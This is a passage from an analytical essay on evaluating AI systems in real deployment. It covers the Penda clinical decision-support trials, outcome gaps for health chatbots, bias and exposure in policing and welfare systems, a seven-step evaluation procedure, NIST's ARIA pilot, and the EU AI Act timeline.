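| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 55% | 48% |

Penda needed two attempts to build a tool that clinicians would use. In the first version, released in February 2024, a clinician had to click a button to ask for advice. Penda's reviewers checked 100 of its responses and found none unsafe, but clinicians used it in only about 60 per cent of visits and often didn't act on correct advice.

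The second version runs automatically whenever the clinician finishes an important part of the patient's record. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell that the clinician can ignore, or a red warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

Penda needed several attempts to decide when the check should run. It first considered running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was reluctant to change it. Penda also had difficulty setting the threshold for a red warning. Early versions raised one whenever the patient's history was incomplete, which was medically reasonable but happened so often that clinicians might have started to ignore the warnings. Penda made that rule more lenient and kept the red warning for missing vital signs. It chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models because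 advice is of little use once the clinician has made a decision.

Penda also worked to get clinicians to use the tool, and the tool's effect grew after that work began. Among clinicians who had the tool, the share of visits in which its first response included a red warning fell from 45 to 35 per cent over the study, so they seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool flagged them.

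None of this tests the redesign on its own, and Penda and OpenAI staff wrote the study. The physicians also judged written records, so a clinician who asks about a fever but doesn't record the answer looks worse than one whom the tool reminds to record it, even if both treat the child the same way. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

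### Whether the patients did better

A later randomised trial at Penda, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and followed them for 14 days. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which again used GPT-4o. Experts decided whether each patient's treatment had failed.

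Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the group with the tool (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without it (2.0 per cent). But the groups had different mixes of clinics. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The best estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

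The trial showed neither that patients got better faster nor that the tool was useless. If the best estimate is right, the tool would prevent about a quarter of treatment failures, but the trial would have needed more patients to confirm this. Detecting modest differences in rarer events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would take over 100,000 patients.

Some benefits would also appear too late for a 14-day study to measure. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard a whoosh in a baby's chest and says the tool helped her catch a heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Finding such a defect early could help the child a great deal without changing the outcome measured at 14 days.

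Experts did rate the clinicians' work more highly with the tool, and the odds that they judged a recorded treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high. But clinicians left much of the tool's advice unused. The experts reviewed 1,000 responses with red warnings and considered 918 safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Trained staff with a carefully designed tool can also fail to use good advice, although this tool had the advantage of working from the patient's record and didn't depend on a worried person knowing what to mention.

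The tool cost about four cents per patient, and patients in its group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. Penda's approach therefore looks worth continuing while researchers collect better evidence. The value of a similar tool is less certain in rural or public clinics, which may lack Penda's electronic records and regular audits but may also have more errors to prevent.

### Conversations without outcomes

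Agweyu and colleagues lost contact with only 90 patients, about 1 per cent. Chatbot makers, by contrast, have the conversations but rarely learn what happened afterwards. If a user stops writing after getting advice to rest, the log looks the same whether the user recovered, went to hospital or died.

Even the SymptomAI study, which surveyed users about diagnoses at the start and again two weeks later, obtained a clinician's diagnosis for only 1,228 of its 13,917 participants (9 per cent). The chatbot's list included the right diagnosis for 77.7 per cent of those people. If we assume nothing about the rest, the chatbot's accuracy across all participants could be anywhere from 7 to 98 per cent.

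The true figure is very unlikely to be near either end of the range. Breda and colleagues found that demographics and type of illness only weakly predicted who would report a diagnosis. Accuracy was also similar, at 72.6 per cent, in a separate panel of 1,509 Americans who had reported diagnoses. But both checks leave out the people who matter most for safety, those with a serious illness who felt reassured and never saw a doctor, because they have no diagnosis to report. This is the selective labels problem again, except that the chatbot's own advice can affect whose outcome is missing.

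Hospital records have a related bias. They include people whom a chatbot needlessly sent to an emergency department, but they include people it wrongly advised to stay home only if the illness got bad enough, and even then they may not mention the chatbot. A health service that looked only at its own records could conclude that chatbots mainly cause unnecessary visits.

Researchers can fill part of this gap by collecting outcomes from everyone. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two Nigerian clinics write a care plan for each patient, then gave them the chance to revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians there examined and treated the same patients and compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests for common conditions provided a further check. This works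 in a clinic because the patient is already there. A chatbot company can't have a doctor examine every user, but it could ask a random sample of users what happened and try harder to reach those who don't reply.

Breda and colleagues had only Fitbit data on people who never saw a doctor. Users whom the chatbot diagnosed with influenza had much higher odds of unusual readings than other users, so those diagnoses are probably informative. Fitbit data are less likely to help check diagnoses of illnesses that don't change heart rate, sleep or movement.

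### What usage data reveal about exposure

Chatbot makers are better placed to measure exposure because they can count conversations by language and approximate location, and estimate how many concern symptoms. Breda and colleagues cite research suggesting that up to one in five chatbot queries relate to medicine, and that nearly 20 per cent of health conversations involve symptoms or a particular condition. If the two figures are comparable, up to about 4 per cent of all chatbot use involves symptoms or a particular condition.

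Counts by language are useful only alongside accuracy by language. If a chatbot gave unsafe advice in 2 per cent of 900,000 symptom conversations in English and 6 per cent of 100,000 in Swahili, the overall rate would be 2.4 per cent. A maker that tracked only this average would hardly notice the higher rate in Swahili. The ChatGPT Health test can't provide accuracy by language, since Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* lists use in languages other than English among the areas for future work.

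Need is much harder to measure, because a log seldom shows whether the user could see a doctor. It makes a large difference to the harm from a wrong answer:

people harmed = people with a serious illness who ask × chance of false reassurance × chance that they then go without care

Suppose that in each of two towns, 1,000 seriously ill people ask a chatbot about their symptoms, and it falsely reassures 100 of them. In the first town, most people have a family doctor, and 80 of the 100 seek care anyway. In the second, the nearest clinic is a day's travel away, and only 20 do. The chatbot has the same error rate in both towns, but 20 people go without care in the first and 80 in the second. The second town may also benefit more from the chatbot's correct answers, since its residents have fewer other places to ask. A fair assessment would count both the harm and the benefit.

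GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) reports on a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* arguing that patients' growing reliance on chatbots is a sign of poor access to healthcare. If that is right, people use chatbots heavily in places where care is hard to get, like the second town. The test of ChatGPT Health found that barriers to care made no significant difference to its advice. But a patient who can't easily return to a clinic may need more cautious advice than one who can.

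Companies can ask users what they plan to do. Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, analysed such answers for two symptom-checking tools from their employer, Infermedica. But some people who plan to see a doctor never go, because they can't afford it or can't get an appointment. To find out how often that happens, a company would have to link conversations to medical records with users' consent, but people who avoid doctors would have few records to link.

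## What the cases share and how to evaluate a system in its setting

A chatbot company can't learn from its logs what happened to its users afterwards, and most of the agencies in the earlier cases had a similar problem. The missing evidence usually came from outside normal use, for example from a victim survey, random audits or actors walking past a camera.

| Case | Test result or headline figure | What it left out | What revealed the omission | Still unknown |
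|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive policing | Forecasts match later police records | Crimes missing from the records | Drug-use estimates in Oakland, a victim survey in Bogotá | How much real patrols distort real forecasts |
| Gunshot sensors, Chicago | 97% accuracy | Alerts that police couldn't settle, and officers' time | A count of what officers found, and a comparison of districts | What share of alerts were gunfire, and the net effect on deaths |
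| Face recognition, Essex | 89% of listed people recognised | Conditions at a live deployment | Actors at a live deployment, with 51% recognised | Why the rates differ, and how the updated software performs |
| Face recognition, London | Ten false alerts in three million scans | Who passes the cameras | Counts of deployments by area and false alerts by race | The Black share of people scanned |
| Bail, New York | Predictions for released defendants | Defendants whom judges detained | Comparisons of strict and lenient judges | How judges would use the program |
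| Tax audits | Errors on the returns audited | Errors on other returns, and taxpayers' race | Random audits, and race estimated from names and neighbourhoods | Whether the racial gap has narrowed |
| Welfare, Amsterdam | Nearly equal wrongful flags by nationality | New applicants, and other groups | A live pilot | Why the errors moved |
| Health chatbots | A relevant condition named in 95% of cases | What users omit or misread | A randomised trial with the public | Whether newer models do better |

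The figures for Chicago, London and the tax audits come from real use instead of a clean benchmark, but they can still mislead because the agencies didn't record everything needed to interpret them.

### Lower accuracy, unequal exposure and selective records

Accuracy clearly fell in real use in Essex and among chatbot users. Amsterdam's model is probably a similar case, since its errors shifted to different groups in the pilot, though the pilot was small. More realistic tests can expose this kind of failure, and developers can often address it, for example by making a chatbot ask more questions.

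In London and Chicago, the main complaint applies even if the technology works equally well everywhere. Nobody has shown that the microphones perform worse on Chicago's South Side than they would elsewhere, but people there get the extra police visits. The tax audits are similar, because much of the racial gap among claimants came from the decision to look for overclaimed credits.

In bail and predictive policing, the records are too selective to show whether the systems stayed accurate, and collecting more of the same kind wouldn't help.

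An evaluator can tell these problems apart by imagining a test set that perfectly matches the place of use. Such a test set would have given Essex the right recognition rate. In London it would not show how often each resident gets scanned, and in New York nobody could build it from the court's files. Several problems can also occur together, as in London, where unequal error rates may add to unequal exposure.

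### Adding officers' decisions to the two-area example

In the opening example, cameras with the same false positive rate produced about 200 false flags a year in one area and 20 in the other. Suppose officers stop the person after 80 per cent of false flags in the first area and 40 per cent in the second:

first area: 200,000 scans × 0.001 × 0.8 = 160 wrongful stops

second area: 20,000 scans × 0.001 × 0.4 = 8 wrongful stops

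The first area now has twenty times as many wrongful stops as the second, although the software is equally accurate in both. Each area has 10,000 residents, so there is one wrongful stop for every 63 residents in the first and one for every 1,250 in the second.

| Change | Wrongful stops, first area | Wrongful stops, second area | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 8 | 20 to 1 |
| The developer halves the false positive rate | 80 | 4 | 20 to 1 |
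| Police halve the scans in the first area | 80 | 8 | 10 to 1 |
| Officers in the first area act on 40% of false flags | 80 | 8 | 10 to 1 |
| Police make both of the last two changes | 40 | 8 | 5 to 1 |

Each change alone prevents 80 wrongful stops in the first area, but better software does not change the ratio. The changes also differ in how many correct matches they lose. Halving the scans would lose about half of the correct matches in that area. Officers could dismiss mostly false flags by comparing the pictures more carefully, but if they simply ignored half of all flags, they would lose half of the correct ones too.

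The 80 and 40 per cent figures would be hard to measure, because a false flag that officers ignore leaves no outcome to count. A force could estimate them by sending volunteers who resemble people on the list past the cameras and recording how officers respond.

### A procedure in seven steps

The steps are in this order because an agency that finds out at the end that nobody recorded the outcomes can't go back and collect them.

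1. Name the action and the harm. The agency writes down what staff will do after a flag, what that does to someone wrongly flagged and what happens if the system misses a real case. It also describes how staff make the decision now, since that is the alternative.

2. Count who will be exposed. The agency estimates scans, scores or conversations by place and by group, and divides them by the number of residents or members. If it deletes the data that would show this, as the Met does with faces, observers can count a sample.

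3. Trace how outcomes enter the records. For correct flags, false flags and missed cases, the agency asks who would notice and who would write it down. This step would have exposed the ShotSpotter audit's reliance on police complaints before anyone calculated an accuracy figure. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), a paper on evidence from deployed systems, warns that some questions may become impossible to answer if nobody plans the data collection around them.

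4. Obtain outcomes for a random sample, or report bounds. A tax agency can do the first, while a court has to compare judges or publish the range of results that the missing outcomes allow.

5. Run a field test, which means a test in the place, at the settings and with the staff of real use. For face recognition, that includes the operating threshold, a watchlist of the usual length and the photographs police actually have.

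6. Introduce the system in stages, with a comparison group. A force with 20 suitable sites could choose ten at random for the first six months. It should measure other work as well, because a system may, in the words of *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification*, "merely shift burdens to new parts of the workflow". Chicago's slower responses to other emergencies are an example.

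7. Publish counts with their denominators, and a rule for stopping that the agency wrote before it started. "Ten false alerts" means little without the number of scans and the share of them in each group.

Publication matters partly because regulators may not otherwise find out. Emily Keaney, deputy commissioner of the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the office had only just learned of bias in the software police use to search the national database. She called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

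### How a small random sample narrows the range

When the outcomes of some cases are unknown, an evaluation can still give a range for the system's error rate. Suppose a welfare agency flags 1,000 applications, and staff settle 600 of them and find that 90 of those flags were wrong. The other 400 remain unresolved, perhaps because the applicant withdrew or the documents were unclear. The share of wrong flags among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 9 per cent, if every unresolved flag was right, to 49 per cent, if every one was wrong.

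The agency then picks 100 of the 400 at random, investigates them fully and finds 30 wrong flags. That suggests about 120 wrong flags among the 400 and 210 among all 1,000, so the estimate is now 21 per cent, give or take four points. The agency would learn much less by investigating the 100 easiest cases instead.

As with tax audits, estimating how many real cases the program misses requires a second random sample, drawn from the applications it did not flag. If real cases are rare, that sample has to be much larger.

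### When to stop a trial

A rule for stopping a trial must set a numerical threshold, which depends on the trial's length. Suppose a police force plans its trial using figures from the second area. It expects one false flag per 1,000 scans and expects officers to stop people after 40 per cent of those flags, which gives 4 wrongful stops per 10,000 scans. It then starts the trial in the first area, where officers act on 80 per cent of false flags, so the real rate is 8 per 10,000.

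| Length of trial | Rule | Chance of pausing if the rate is 4 | Chance of pausing if the rate is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 scans | Pause at the 9th wrongful stop | 2% | 41% |
| 30,000 scans | Pause at the 19th wrongful stop | 4% | 87% |

The force rarely pauses by mistake under either rule, but the short trial would probably miss a doubling of the harm. The long trial would probably detect it, but with about 19 wrongful stops instead of 7. A force that finds 19 unacceptable should reduce the harm of each stop or reconsider the trial, because shortening it would mostly hide the problem.

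These figures assume that wrongful stops are independent, so the force should also count the people and images involved. Some events, such as a serious injury during a mistaken stop, should end a trial regardless of the count.

### NIST's ARIA programme

The US agency NIST has tried to bring context into testing through Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which evaluates applications built on generative AI. Its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of evaluation. Model testing checks what an application can do, red teaming has people try to break it, and field testing studies how people engage with it in regular use.

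Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Testers asked them about television series without wanting to learn the plot, planned meals or planned trips. The spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information that a chatbot should withhold. NIST (2025) published example scores for three pairings of application and task, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk:

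| Application and task | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trips | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The fixed prompts made the application look safer than it did with people on the trip and television tasks, but riskier on the meal task. The meal prompts were difficult requests, including meals for people with a nut allergy or coeliac disease and burgers "the more raw, the better". On one risk question, the meal application scored 9.00 with these prompts and 1.88 with field testers, who could ask for any meal they liked. So a fixed test can exaggerate a risk as well as hide it. The lower field score is also weak evidence of safety for someone with coeliac disease, since the small group of testers may have included nobody with that condition.

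The television result shows why it helps to ask users. Field testers reported no spoilers from application B, but gave it middling ratings for helpfulness and completeness. It may have avoided spoilers partly by saying too little.

Some caution is needed when interpreting the scores. NIST warns against comparing them across applications, and the levels use partly different questions, so small differences between levels mean little. In 111 of 964 early judgements, annotators also said they couldn't tell whether an answer had broken the rules.

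ARIA's field testing was less realistic than a field test at an agency, because its testers followed instructions to imagine they wanted to plan a meal or a trip. The pilot produced 508 annotated conversations across all three levels, whereas in an earlier document NIST had envisaged field tests with several thousand people "under test or control conditions". That design would come closer to measuring benefit and harm, because the control condition would show what people do without the application.

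The pilot also didn't measure exposure. Its method suits the maker of a chatbot better than a police force deciding where to park a van. Later work is more adaptable. NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026, and its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), whose comment period closed on 6 October, describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. An agency could choose to add exposure counts to such an assessment.

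### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act does create legal duties. Among the systems it doesn't ban, its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" ones, which include systems used in law enforcement, employment and credit. Of the cases in the table, only Amsterdam's took place in the EU, and a new version of Smart Check would probably count as high-risk.

Benchmarks have two main roles in the EU AI Act. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for measuring it (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues explain in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that benchmarks will also help officials decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. The second use is easier to defend because that decision depends largely on what a model can do.

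For high-risk systems, the danger is that people accept a good score in place of evidence from where the system is used. Eriksson and colleagues, at the Commission's own research centre, reviewed about 110 critical studies of benchmarks. They cite a finding that more than 70 per cent of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other domains. They also object to one-time tests that ignore how models interact with people and other systems.

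The AI Act doesn't rely on benchmarks alone. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* requires public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect "in the specific context", how it could harm those groups, how people will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong.

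Together, the articles address every term in the accounting for wrongful actions. Article 15 covers error rates, and Article 27 covers frequency of use and human oversight. But Article 27 requires descriptions, not the counts needed in the two-area example. A police force could write that it will use cameras twice a week in busy places and that officers will check each alert, which might satisfy an official without revealing a twentyfold gap. The organisation must notify the authorities of the results, but the article doesn't require it to publish them or collect random outcomes.

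The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires providers, usually the companies that developed the systems, to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life after release. The agencies that use the system may supply this data, but the duty excludes "sensitive operational data" from police forces. If forces read that phrase broadly, it could cover the data on scans, alerts and stops that an evaluator most needs.

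Most of these duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the main high-risk rules:

| Date | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general start date |
| 2 August 2027 | Every member state needs at least one "sandbox", where developers can test systems under supervision |
| 2 September 2027 | The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
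| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as policing and credit, including accuracy and impact assessments |
| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The delay happened because companies need technical standards to show that they comply, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

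Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the monitoring duty as applicable since August 2026 for AI in some regulated products. But providers have to monitor compliance with requirements that don't yet apply, so the duty may have little effect before 2028.

Two of the July changes should make evaluation in context easier. One lets agencies that use a high-risk system, not just its developer, process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect bias. Without such data, an agency can't calculate error rates by group. The other confirms that developers with a testing plan may test many high-risk systems in real conditions before release, either alone or with an agency that plans to use them.

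### Objections to testing in the field

Field tests are rare, which suggests that they are hard to run. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026) reviewed papers on using AI agents for social good and found 30 simulations, 12 offline benchmarks and 11 user studies, but only five field studies.

Cost is the obvious reason to rely on benchmarks instead of field tests. Developers can rerun a benchmark after every change, while a field test needs staff, volunteers and often lawyers. But much of the work in a field evaluation is counting things the agency already logs, and the rest can cost little compared with the contract. A city that paid about $9 million a year for gunshot sensors could have afforded to investigate a few hundred random alerts thoroughly. A small council can't always afford its own field test, but it could use another council's if the conditions are similar, and count its own exposure.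 If even that costs more than the system is likely to save, the council has a good reason not to buy the system.

Field tests are also small, but a small test can detect a large failure. With 50 people on a watchlist, each walking past once, a recognition rate of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 points. A test of that size can distinguish 50 per cent from the laboratory's 89 per cent, but it cannot detect a five-point difference between two groups. Measuring rare false alerts takes far more data. To be reasonably sure that the false positive rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 independent passes without a false alert. Testers can therefore use volunteers to measure misses and counts from normal operation to measure false alerts, provided that someone checks the alerts officers did not act on.

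Comparing sites is harder. If one town reports a 50 per cent recognition rate and another 70 per cent, the difference could come from the software, the light or the photographs. *CIRCLE* (2026) proposes a six-stage framework that combines field tests, red teaming and long-term studies to produce evidence "comparable across sites yet sensitive to local context". Achieving both in full will probably be difficult. In a modest version, every site would report the same few counts, record the settings it used and run the same fixed benchmark alongside the field test. If the benchmark scores match but the field results don't, local conditions are a more likely cause than the software. The two Essex figures are informative largely because both testers used the same threshold.

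The most serious objection is that a field test can hurt the people in it. An agency can reduce the risk by first running the system in the background, where flags have no consequences, and by using volunteers. But a background test can't show what staff do with a flag, so at some point staff have to use the flags in real decisions about people. That is very hard to justify when a mistake means weeks in jail. It is easier to justify when the harm from a mistake is brief and reversible, the trial is small, and the people in it could benefit from the system.

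Skipping the field test still leaves people exposed to harm. According to the Federal Trade Commission, Rite Aid used face recognition for years without tracking its false matches, so its customers were in effect subjects in a test with no stopping rule. An agency that can't justify trying a system on a few hundred people under close supervision can hardly justify using it on a whole city without that supervision.

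### When a benchmark is enough

*Whose Good, Whose Place?* states the limit of a benchmark result: it "supports a claim about task performance". Sometimes that is the only claim anyone needs. A developer checking whether an update has broken something can rerun the benchmark. An agency with ten possible vendors can use a benchmark to choose two for a field test.

A benchmark can also be enough to reject a system. If face recognition software misses half the people in bright light with fresh photographs, there's little point in testing it on a dark street with old ones. But a poor score justifies rejection only if the benchmark is no harder than real use. ARIA's meal planner might have looked much worse on the fixed prompts alone than most users would have found it.

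A benchmark may be enough to approve a system when a mistake does little harm, the user can easily see and correct it, and the system doesn't determine who gets attention from an authority. Software that sorts holiday photographs by location meets these conditions. So does a program that transcribes a clerk's own dictation, if the clerk reads the text before sending it. The same program would need a field test if a court used it to transcribe defendants with many accents, because the person harmed by an error might never see the transcript.
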